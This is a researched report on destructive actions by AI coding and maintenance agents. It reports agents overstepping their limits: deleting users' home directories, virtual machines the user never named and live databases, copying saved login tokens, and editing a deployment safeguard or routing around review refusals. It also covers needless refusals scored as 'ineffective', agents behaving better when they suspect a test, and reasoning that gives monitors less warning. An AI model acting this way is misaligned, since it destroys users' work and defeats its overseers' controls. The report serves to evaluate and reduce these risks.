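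Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, shop and telephone tasks in τ²-bench. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The largest gains came from weaker models on airline tasks, such as a rise from 0.29 to 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest models usually did worse with POLAR, and Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on shop tasks.

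Even the gains may have little to do with the search. For one model on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed every rule except those for exact inverses. No such rules existed for the airline's tools, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Some airline tasks probably reward an agent for leaving a booking alone, and a program that blocks every change does well on those.

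POLAR blocked actions 1,745 times in these tests, nearly half the time because of effects outside the system. In the shop tasks, it most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may have been entitled to request. Kang and colleagues also point out that the scores don't measure prevented harm. POLAR never runs the inverse steps to see whether they work. It seems more useful for writing down undo plans that engineers can inspect and test than for deciding which actions to block.

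### When the instructions change halfway

An agent may also need to undo work that was correct when it did it, because someone has changed the instructions. *Revisable by Design*, from April 2026, sorts actions into four classes for this purpose: no outside effect (I), reversible (R), compensable (K), and irreversible or too costly to compensate (X). These resemble the R0 to R4 classes, but the paper also uses them to describe a whole task. Its reversibility ratio is the share of the available tools that are in class I or R:

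ρ = (number of I and R tools) ÷ (number of all tools)

An agent with eight tools that read or make reversible changes and two that send messages has a ratio of 0.8. The ratio is easy to calculate before a job starts, and adding an undo command to a tool raises it. But it doesn't measure how often the agent uses each tool or how much harm the tool can do, so an agent with 19 tools for reading and one for deleting the live queue has a ratio of 0.95. The paper's estimate that at least (1 − ρ) × *n* of *n* actions will have unavoidable negative consequences therefore holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often and the new instructions conflict with those actions.

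The paper's method for handling changed instructions is more convincing. The agent finds the earliest K or X action that conflicts with the new instructions, goes back to just before it, compensates for what followed and makes a new plan. This removes the conflict while keeping the good work that came before it.

In tests with simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and restarting from scratch scored 3.17, a difference small enough to be chance. But restarting discarded an average of 11.4 completed actions per run, compared with 0.8 for this method. If a hospital manager tells an agent halfway through a night's updates to leave the pharmacy alone, the agent should reverse only the pharmacy change and anything that depended on it.

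### Restarting the laboratory's order system

Suppose the hospital has a second server that carries test orders from the wards to the laboratory. A doctor orders a potassium test in the EHR, which sends the order to the server. The server acknowledges the order, queues it and passes it to the laboratory's computer. The laboratory staff need the order to know which tests to run on the tube of blood. The server has become slow, so an agent plans to change one of its memory settings and restart it. The times and numbers in this example are invented.

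| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The agent takes a snapshot. Twelve orders are waiting |
| 2:00 to 2:10 | The server delivers those 12. Another 30 arrive, and it delivers 25 of them |
| 2:10 | The agent changes the setting and restarts the server, but the program won't start |
| 2:20 | The agent restores the 2:00 snapshot, and the program runs again |

The restored server is exactly as it was at 2:00, which is the trouble.

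| Orders | After the restore |
|---|---|
| The 12 that were waiting at 2:00 | They are back in the queue, so the laboratory gets them twice |
| The 25 that arrived and went out after 2:00 | The laboratory has them, but the server has no record of them |
| The 5 still waiting at 2:10 | They have vanished, although the EHR shows them as sent |
| Any that doctors placed from 2:10 to 2:20 | They arrive late, provided the EHR keeps trying |

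Five patients' orders are missing, but a severity score like STRATUS's would probably still rate this outcome a success because the program is running, the alert has cleared and a test order goes through.

The agent would have done better to restore only the old memory setting and restart the program with the current queue. The five waiting orders would then have gone out. A restart can still lose orders that were only in memory if the server acknowledges orders before writing them to disk. It can also send an order twice if the laboratory accepted it just before the server stopped and the server had not yet recorded the delivery.

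Meanwhile, staff have acted on what they could see. One nurse notices that the laboratory has no order for her patient, calls, and sends the tube with a handwritten form. If the order then arrives from the queue, somebody may take blood a second time. A technician with a tube and no order may set it aside until it is too old to test. A doctor whose screen shows "sent" assumes the laboratory is busy and waits. If a doctor cancelled one of the 12 orders at 2:05, the restored server sends the original again with no sign of the cancellation.

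The agent can restart the server more safely by emptying the queue first. It tells the server to stop accepting new orders, which then wait in the EHR, and lets it deliver those it already has. Once the laboratory has confirmed the last order, the agent restarts the server, sends a test order for a fictitious patient and reopens the connection. It then compares the EHR's list of orders with the laboratory's and resends any that are missing. Duplicates do no harm if every order has its own number and the laboratory's computer ignores numbers it has already received. This takes a few minutes longer than a plain restart, and the agent should warn the wards before it begins.

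### Where undo ends

None of these techniques can recall information that has left the hospital, such as orders that a wrong setting has sent to another clinic.

Physical effects also remain. The technician's spoiled tube cannot be tested, and a fresh sample taken at four o'clock shows the patient's potassium at that time, not at two o'clock. If an agent opens the wrong valve at a waterworks, closing it doesn't put the water back, and some households may have low pressure until the reservoir refills.

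Lost time also cannot be undone. STRATUS can return the servers to their starting state after each failed attempt, but patients wait longer each time. A hospital should therefore limit the total length of the interruption as well as the number of commands. For instance, once clinicians had been unable to place orders for five minutes, the agent would have to stop experimenting, restore the service to its last working state and call the engineer.

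Other people's changes set the tightest limit on undoing actions on a busy server. STRATUS's lock stops its own agents from writing at the same time, but it doesn't stop doctors from placing orders. Waghmare and Sufi's tests showed how restoring an old copy can erase a colleague's later edit, and the order server receives a new order every 20 seconds. Restoring the snapshot was safe only until the first order after 2:00. An agent should therefore record, with each undo plan, when that plan stops being safe. After that, it has to fix the fault while keeping the new orders.

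## How OpenAI trained its coding agents to avoid destructive actions

Undo tools limit the damage after an agent takes a bad action, while training can make the agent less likely to take one. Since 2025, OpenAI has trained its coding agents to leave other people's work alone, and it has published test scores for most of them. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model still deleted users' files in July 2026.

### Penalties for side effects

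Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score for clearing a disk depends only on the free space at the end, deleting a live queue raises it as much as deleting expired logs.

In 2017, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proposed teaching an agent one skill for doing a task and another for returning to the starting position. Before each step, the agent estimates whether it could still get back, and if that looks doubtful, it abandons the attempt and resets. They tested this on simulated robots, for which the starting position is always a good place to return to. Returning a busy hospital server to its starting state would discard the orders that had arrived since.

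A year later, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty for closing off options, called relative reachability. The agent's reward becomes

reward = task reward − β × *d*

where β is a weight that the designer chooses and *d* measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states of the world:

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(0, *R*₀(*s*) − *R*(*s*))

*R*(*s*) is how easily the agent could reach state *s* from the present situation, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediately). *R*₀(*s*) is the same quantity for a baseline, such as the situation if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is small for actions the agent can easily reverse and larger for irreversible ones.

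Suppose the hospital's results server has 1,000 possible states and freeing the disk earns a reward of 1 (both numbers are invented). Deleting the expired logs makes the 10 states in which they exist unreachable, so *d* is 0.01, and the agent gains from deleting them only if β is below 100. If β is 200, the deletion scores 1 − 2 = −1. Doing nothing is the baseline and scores 0, so the agent leaves the logs alone and the disk fills up. For any job with unavoidable side effects, the agent's best choice is to do nothing once β exceeds the reward divided by the smallest *d* that the job requires.

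Lowering β doesn't teach the agent which deletions matter. If deleting the live queue and deleting the logs each make 10 states unreachable, both get the same penalty unless somebody weights the states differently.

The choice of baseline can also cause problems. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, an agent penalized for departing from the starting state takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, which would be irreversible. OpenAI's coding agents also interfered with other people's changes, but presumably just because the changes were in their way.

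### Training with a simulated user

People often keep editing a project while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works on it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests and risks, Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. Even an instruction such as "clean the folder" could lead to commands that permanently delete files or discard unsaved changes.

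OpenAI therefore had a second model play the user during training and make conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it did not revert those edits. For example, an agent might be renaming a function in twenty files when the simulated user changes one of the files and the project's tests start to fail. Restoring the old file may be the quickest way to make the tests pass, but it would erase the user's work.

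This reward is much narrower than a side-effect penalty. The agent can still change or delete anything else, so it has little reason to stop working. But the reward has to outweigh whatever the agent gains by reverting. If finishing earns 1 and reverting the edit would raise the chance of finishing from 40% to 70%, the reward for leaving the edit alone must be more than 0.3. These numbers are also invented, and OpenAI's system cards don't give the real weights.

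An agent trained this way should learn that a change it didn't make may belong to somebody. That would help with the shared files in Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests, where restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's edit. But the training does not directly cover files that existed before the job began, disks outside the project or services that people are using. For example, an agent that restarted the results server's forwarding program would cut the wards off from their results but still earn the full reward, because it reverted nobody's edit.

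OpenAI used the same method for GPT-5.2-Codex (*Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, 2025) and its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) adds that OpenAI also put instructions into the Codex command-line program so that the model would clear up conflicting edits with the user before proceeding.

### The destructive-actions scores

To check the training, OpenAI built a test of whether an agent preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The score is apparently the share of test runs in which the agent succeeds, so 0.75 would mean it failed in a quarter of them. OpenAI deliberately adds the user's changes to cause problems, so failures should be much rarer in ordinary work.

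| Model | Score | System card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, then 0.88 when retested | April and July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | July 2026 |
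| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | July 2026 |

It's hard to tell how much of the rise came from the simulated user. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model that OpenAI described training this way, scored 0.05 more than GPT-5.1-Codex, which had gained 0.04 over its predecessor. The biggest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI added the instructions about conflicting edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms that the company tested and released earlier models with extra prompting to prevent overwriting. The cards don't separate the effect of the prompting from that of the training.

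OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the agent had to undo its own changes after a long job and leave the user's in place. GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 0.88 on the main test but only 0.08 on this one for preserving the user's work, so a good score on one kind of coding work did not predict a good score on the other. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI trained for this kind of clean-up, scored 0.57. GPT-5.5 improved much more at removing exactly its own changes, from 0.18 to 0.52.

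The main score has the same weakness as a penalty with a very large β: an agent could score well by doing nothing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also reported how often a model both overwrote nothing and completed the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, each scored 0.44, ahead of the smaller Terra (0.37) and Luna (0.32). Sol overwrote something in about 17% of runs, and in another 39% it overwrote nothing but got the task wrong.

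OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to work without the extra cautious prompting. Sol failed 17% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5 in the same card. OpenAI described Sol's score as slightly lower, though Sol failed about 40% more often. The card doesn't give the number of runs, so some of the difference could be chance.

### Three machines that nobody named

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also tested how it would behave in the company's own coding work. Researchers cut recorded sessions short and had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue them, while another model simulated the computer's responses. A monitoring model then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

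Sol took more grade 3 actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model. In an earlier preview card, OpenAI had reported the tendency to exceed users' intent. The company stressed that such behaviour was still rare.

In one case OpenAI summarised, a user authorised Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol looked in one place, didn't find those names, and chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed folders of work. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved changes on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected. In another case, a user asked Sol to keep running a job that could not read its cloud files. Sol searched hidden folders for saved login tokens and copied them to another machine, much as the PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file.

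An engineer who could not find machine 1 would probably suspect that she was looking in the wrong place or had an outdated list. Either would be a reason to stop rather than substitute machine 5. On a hospital network, machine 5 might be the server that holds the wards' results.

### The deleted home directories

GPT-5.6's system card appeared on 9 July 2026, and users began reporting lost files within about a week. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, lost almost everything on his Mac. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that his screenshot showed a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost the contents of a live database after GPT-5.6 Sol ran what it described as "destructive integration tests". Joey Kudish said the agent had given a helper agent a wrong or incomplete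 path, and the helper had started deleting files from his home directory. He recovered the files from backups.

On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, described what OpenAI had found in a handful of these reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). On Macs and Linux computers, the $HOME setting holds the location of the user's home directory. Sol sometimes tried to point $HOME at a temporary folder, then made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted $HOME itself. This mistake is easy to make when an agent changes the setting in one command and cleans up in another. The second command may still use the original value, in which case it deletes the user's files instead of the temporary folder.

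Sottiaux said this was most common when people gave Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox or Auto-review. The sandbox normally limits Codex to changing files in the current project and blocks network access. Auto-review, which OpenAI had introduced in April, has a separate agent approve or deny actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

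His explanation fits Shumer's case well and Kudish's fairly well, since both probably involved a wrong path. It doesn't fit the virtual machines or the database, where Sol ran tests that emptied the tables.

OpenAI promised to update its standing instructions to the model, guide more users to safer modes and add checks to the surrounding software, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. Sottiaux said the accidental deletions happened "extremely rarely" but gave no figure. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported on 20 August that the company had fixed the fault. Daily News' short summary, *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, lists the measures as instructions not to reuse settings such as $HOME, stronger checks on risky deletions, and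 more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI probably fixed the instructions and checks first, since new training only helps once users have a model that has been through it. When OpenAI released an updated Sol for ChatGPT on 6 August, Codex was still running the July version (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026).

### Why the problem returned

The problem may have persisted. In March 2026, a user in Australia reported that Codex, running GPT-5.4 with full access, had deleted files from his desktop and several project folders (*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum). GPT-5.4 had a score of 0.86. Another user in the thread reported asking Codex to delete unnecessary project files and losing about 700 gigabytes from across the drive.

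The training probably failed to prevent these accidents because it was too narrow. The simulated user protected only edits that appeared during a job, not home directories or virtual machines. GPT-5.3-Codex's two very different scores support this explanation. But it doesn't explain why Sol overstepped more often than GPT-5.5, which had much the same kind of training.

OpenAI suspects that part of the reason is Sol's greater persistence when it reasons for longest. The effect could also be stronger when the instructions emphasised persistence. This makes sense if training mostly rewards finished tasks. An agent that gives up when machine 1 is missing gets no reward, while one that deletes something else may convince a careless grader that it has finished. Overeagerness, an agent's tendency to exceed its authorisation in order to finish a task, could therefore be a side effect of the same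 training that makes agents useful.

The trend started before Sol. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on the destructive-actions test, but the commentator Zvi noted in *GPT 5.5* that it seemed more likely to take aggressive actions in OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work. A model can evidently get better at protecting a user's edits while overstepping more often elsewhere. The evidence that persistence is the cause is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not published a comparison of models that differ only in their rewards for finishing tasks.

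OpenAI also blames permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. This explains the virtual machine incident, since the user had named three machines without explicitly ruling out others. It doesn't explain the home directory incident, in which Sol seems to have got the location wrong rather than decided that it was entitled to delete Shumer's files.

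These two kinds of failure need different remedies. Teaching a model to respect the limits of its authority would help with the machines, but it wouldn't help an agent that believes it is deleting its own scratch folder. That agent needs to check what a path refers to before deleting it, or to run on software that blocks the deletion of home directories. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar mistake by Claude, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI's models.

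Dropping the extra prompting could also have contributed. The score fell at the same time, and one of OpenAI's first responses in July was to change the instructions again. The Replit and PocketOS deletions showed that a prompt is a weak safeguard, but removing it can still make accidents more frequent.

The lack of a sandbox explains the size of the losses better than it explains the agent's behaviour. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Vaughan (2026) found that every reported deletion involved full access and none happened with the sandbox or approval requests on. This is good evidence that the sandbox works, though an agent may attempt the same deletion inside one and fail, and the attempt may go unreported. OpenAI had also given users a reason to turn the protection off, because before April the only alternative to full access was a mode that often asked for approval. A sandbox also offers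 less protection during maintenance, because an agent that has to restart the forwarding program needs access to it.

### Results from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next flagship model did much better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes broader training on many different situations, including ones about what common sense requires of an agent. OpenAI also penalised unauthorised actions that came up in other tasks.

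OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items to confuse the model, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which told the model when to ask the user before acting.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
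|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The policy eliminated Sol's destructive actions but did not reduce service disruption for either model. The differences in service disruption are small enough to be chance. A model may also find it easier to recognise that it should ask before a purchase or deletion than before an interruption. A hospital that writes its own policy should explicitly name restarts and disconnections.

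OpenAI wrote two further tests after Astra's training had finished, so the model could not have practised on them. In one, Sol tried to get round a refusal by Auto-review in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, and Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but an agent that looks for a way around about one barrier in five is a poor candidate for unsupervised access to a hospital's firewall.

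OpenAI repeated the simulation of its own coding work with 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times at grade 3 or above and Astra 34 times, or roughly once every 740 tasks for Sol and once every 1,600 for Astra. If the same rates applied, a hospital that gave agents 500 tasks a month could expect about eight serious oversteps a year from Sol and four from Astra. Nobody has shown that they would apply. Hospital maintenance is different work, and the simulation covered only the last stage of each task.

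One of Astra's flags resembles a change-control problem. A user asked it to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard allowed only the main version to go live, so Astra changed the deployment program to permit an exception and tried again. This case is less clear than the deleted machines because the user had asked for the deployment, but the people who set up the safeguard may well have meant it to restrict that user too. Astra also drew more flags than Sol for searching for login details.

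Models may behave better when they suspect a test. Astra's written reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer grade 3 flags than Sol, so stated suspicion doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated suspicion might.

Astra's mistakes may be harder to catch in advance. Sol's reasoning tended to mention its plans to delete or revert something, which made it easier to monitor. Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour overall. OpenAI expects that monitors watching only a model's actions would still detect many highly destructive ones, but a monitor that detects a deletion only from the command has less time to stop it.

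### From code repositories to live servers

OpenAI does not seem to have published any result showing that training on code repositories, which hold a project's files and their history, makes an agent more careful with live infrastructure. The destructive-actions scores come from coding tasks in repositories, and the workplace tests used office software. Neither set of tests gave the agent control of a server that other people were using.

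Astra's encouraging results on unfamiliar tests suggest that some restraint carries over to new situations. They don't show that this restraint came from the simulated user, because OpenAI had changed much else, including the initial training data and the grading of later tasks. In earlier results, however, GPT-5.3-Codex's caution did not carry over even from normal coding to cleaning up code.

Live servers also lack some features that this training depends on. In a repository, another person's work appears as a changed file, and a grader can compare the files afterwards. On the results server, other people's work arrives as messages, and a restart may cause a delay on a ward without changing any file. A grader that only compared files would then not penalize a three-hour interruption.

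Ordinary coding tasks can also damage infrastructure. In an incident reported in dev.ua's *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss*, a developer used Codex to write a script that would remove unneeded files from his company's cloud storage. When the script ran, it deleted all but 34 kilobytes of 3 terabytes, although he got the data back.

A complaint about GPT-6 Sol, a different model from Astra, describes a situation closer to hospital maintenance. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger claimed that the agent wrecked a server it was only supposed to restart, at a cost of more than $10,000. Systemd starts and supervises the other services on most Linux machines, so damaging it can stop everything at once. This is one customer's unverified account, and it doesn't show how often such things happen.

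A developer could test for carry-over by training two copies of a model that differed only in whether they had practised with the simulated user. Both would then do maintenance jobs on a simulated server while messages kept arriving. If the copy that had practised lost fewer messages and finished as many jobs, the training would have helped. The developer could also train agents on such a server, rewarding them for keeping the messages moving. Some jobs would have to include a safe and necessary restart, or an agent could earn the reward by leaving every server alone.

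## How Anthropic tests for destructive actions on live systems

Anthropic has tested its Claude models on systems closer to a live server than the code repositories and office software in OpenAI's tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, describes a test on a simulated live system and another that restarts real coding sessions. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work.

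Earlier versions of the model had given the company reason to worry. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, reports that when someone asked one of them to end a single evaluation, it shut down every user's evaluations despite specific warnings to be careful. A hospital would have the same problem with an agent that stopped every program on a server to restart one.

### A simulated live system

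In each run of the first test, Anthropic asks the model to finish a job that is already under way. The job is hard to complete without side effects, time is short and nobody is available to answer questions, much as on the hospital's results server at two in the morning. The scenario tempts the model to take a destructive step that nobody authorised. A second model makes up the output of every command, so no real server is involved.

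A model can fail by taking a destructive action, such as disrupting other users or services, or by being "ineffective". It is ineffective if it refuses before finding out whether there is a real obstacle, or gives up at the first difficulty without looking for a safe alternative. On the results server, the grades might look like this:

| What the agent does about the full disk | Likely grade |
|---|---|
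| Deletes "old_messages" without looking inside | Destructive |
| Refuses to touch anything because the server belongs to a hospital | Ineffective |
| Looks inside the folder, leaves it alone and deletes the expired logs | Pass |
| Searches properly, finds nothing safe to delete and explains why it stopped | Pass |

An agent therefore can't score well by doing nothing, as it could on OpenAI's main test.

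Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for a total failure rate of 0.8%. Anthropic showed the older models' results in a chart. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* puts their failure rates at 25.0% for Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Opus 4.6. Failure First, another analysis of the card, gives the same figure for Opus 4.6.

These totals combine both kinds of failure, so they don't measure destructive actions alone. Some of the fall from 25.0% to 0.8% may have come from models giving up less often, although Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of each kind.

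### Restarting sessions just before the damage

For the second test, Anthropic searched its internal records of Claude Code, its coding agent, for sessions in which a model had done something destructive without explicit permission. Examples include deleting files, stopping other jobs and forcing changes into a Git repository. Researchers cut each record off just before the destructive action and had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview choose the next action. Another model then classified that action as clearly destructive, borderline or harmless, and doing nothing would count as a pass.

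According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 40% to 48% of the time. It's unclear whether these ranges include the borderline cases.

Anthropic used two sets of sessions, one in which Opus 4.6 had gone wrong and one in which versions of Mythos Preview had gone wrong. Using both was sensible because a model tends to look bad on sessions chosen for its own mistakes. Mythos Preview did better on both sets, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the set. A model may also behave differently when it continues a session another model began.

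Even in these sessions, both models avoided the destructive action more than half the time. In the same situation, an agent may delete a folder in one run and check it first in another, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will go well.

### Why the two results are so far apart

The main reason is where the runs start. The first test puts a model in a situation that might tempt it, while the second starts at a point where a model has already done damage. To turn the second result into a rate for ordinary work, a hospital would need to know how often its agents reach such a point:

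destructive sessions = share of sessions that reach such a point × chance of a destructive action there

If one session in 1,000 reached such a point (an invented figure) and the model then acted destructively 20% of the time, one session in 5,000 would end in damage.

An agent's earlier actions in a session can also affect what it does next. Outside testers checked whether Mythos Preview would interfere with AI safety research. It never did when it started afresh, but when the record already contained small acts of interference, one version continued them in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. Similarly, an agent that takes over a half-finished maintenance job may continue a bad plan because it appears to be under way.

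The tests also give different estimates of how much the models improved. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, failures fell by about 90% on the first test, but destructive actions fell by only about half on the second. The first test could overstate the improvement if its made-up servers are simpler than real ones or easier to recognise as a test. The second could understate it, because Anthropic chose sessions because they had gone wrong. A hospital deciding whether to upgrade would be safer assuming that the newer model halves the risk.

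### The cards after Mythos Preview

Anthropic noticed the problem before it built these tests. In February, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 described the model as "at times overly agentic" because it took risky actions without asking first.

The results below are for models Anthropic released after Mythos Preview. Those for Opus 4.7 come from Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, which summarises that model's system card. The rest come from Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are versions of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards.

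| Model | Month in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April | Fewer reckless or destructive actions than Opus 4.6, but more than Mythos Preview |
| Opus 4.8 | May | Significantly fewer than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, with milder cases in Anthropic's own use |
| Mythos 5 | June | Still sometimes reckless or destructive, and slightly behind Mythos Preview on behaviour overall |
| Opus 5 | July | The best overall score so far on Anthropic's behavioural audit |
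| Mythos 5.1 | September | Slightly worse than Opus 5 overall, but less likely to ignore explicit constraints |

None of these results is a failure rate. The cards for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no section on either of the April tests, and their main evidence on behaviour is an automated audit. In the Opus 4.8 audit, one model ran 2,600 simulated sessions with Opus 4.8, based on about 1,300 scenario descriptions. Another model scored each session on several dozen qualities, from honesty to willingness to help with misuse.

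The audit covers far more situations than the April tests did, but nobody can convert its scores into deleted folders per 1,000 jobs. A model's overall score could also improve while the part of it that matters most to a hospital gets worse.

Two findings matter more for maintenance than the overall scores. Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify. An agent that reads "the ward manager has approved the restart" in a ticket needs to confirm the approval before it acts. In Anthropic's own use, Opus 4.8 sometimes kept retrying requests after a "Too Many Requests" error, against its instructions. Repeated requests to an overloaded results server could prolong an outage.

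No comparable failure rate seems to be public for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarised its tests of two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The summaries cover honesty, misuse and hidden instructions from attackers, but give no rate for destructive actions. The clearest public figure for destruction on a simulated live system is therefore still for a model from April that most customers could not use. In the same summaries, Anthropic also reports that in August it raised its estimate of the risk from unintended model behaviour from very low to low, after incidents during cybersecurity testing.

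### Calm, frustration and stopping to think

Anthropic also examined the internal workings of earlier versions of Mythos Preview to find out what leads to destructive actions. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. Researchers had the model read stories about characters feeling a particular emotion and identified the pattern in those numbers that matched the emotion. They found patterns for traits such as perfectionism by comparing models told to play different personalities. These patterns represent concepts and don't show that the model feels anything.

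The researchers then restarted coding sessions just before a destructive action, as in the second test. While the model produced its next step, they strengthened or weakened one pattern at a time, a technique called steering.

| Strengthened pattern | Stopping to reason | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, such as "peaceful" or "relaxed" | Less often | More often |
| Frustration or paranoia | More often | Less often |
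| Rigour, such as "perfectionist" or "cautious" | More often | Less often |

A similar relationship appeared without steering. Just before destructive actions, positive emotion patterns such as calm were stronger on average than in similar sessions where the model stopped to reason and did no harm. The patterns for negative emotions and rigour were weaker.

Anthropic did not fully expect the result for emotions. It tentatively suggests that positive patterns push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it dwell on what could go wrong, as unhappy people often do. It may also be simply that anything that makes the model stop and reason protects against damage. The researchers generally found that reasoning first made destructive actions less likely.

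The experiments used earlier versions of the model in which the problem was worse, and only coding sessions that had already gone wrong once. In the comparison without steering, the model had stopped to reason in every harmless case, so the comparison cannot separate what leads to restraint from what leads to reasoning. Steering is better evidence of cause, but the published effect is the difference between strengthening a pattern and weakening it, which does not show how either change compares with the unaltered model.

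A pattern's name can also be misleading. When researchers strengthened the pattern named "unsafe and risky code", the model searched for login details less, in many cases because it refused to continue.

Zvi notes that Opus 4.7 still sometimes reacted badly when frustrated, though less often than earlier models. This is not a reason to frustrate an agent on purpose. A more practical step is to have the agent write down what could go wrong before it runs any command that changes a server. This takes a few seconds per command, and a hospital could measure the benefit by running the same practice jobs with and without it.

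### What a failure rate means in use

At a failure rate of 0.8%, 1,000 comparable tasks would produce about eight failures. Based on Mythos Preview's figures, the agent would do something destructive in about three of them and leave the work undone in the other five. After roughly 230 such tasks, the chance of at least one destructive action would reach 50%.

However, Anthropic designed every test scenario to be tempting, and few maintenance jobs are. A hospital whose agents do 500 jobs a month, or 6,000 a year, could expect 18 destructive actions a year if every job were as tempting as the test scenarios. If only one job in 50 were that tempting, the hospital could expect about one destructive action every three years. It could estimate its share of tempting jobs by counting those in which an agent meets an obstacle that the ticket doesn't cover.

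Rates from monitoring real use also need converting to rates per job. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one response from the model, and a maintenance job might take 100 of them. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of a workaround, about 1% of jobs would include at least one. The true share is probably lower, because Anthropic gave 0.01% as an upper limit and several workarounds may occur in the same job.

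Showing that an agent almost never causes damage takes a great many trials. Suppose its true failure rate is *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that an agent with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing them all without a destructive action. For small rates, that takes about 3 ÷ *p* trials.

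| Rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

If the agent fails once, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials in total. At 500 jobs a month, a hospital would run only 30,000 in five years, and it would probably replace the model several times in that period. Evidence for rates this low has to come mostly from simulations or from many hospitals pooling their records.

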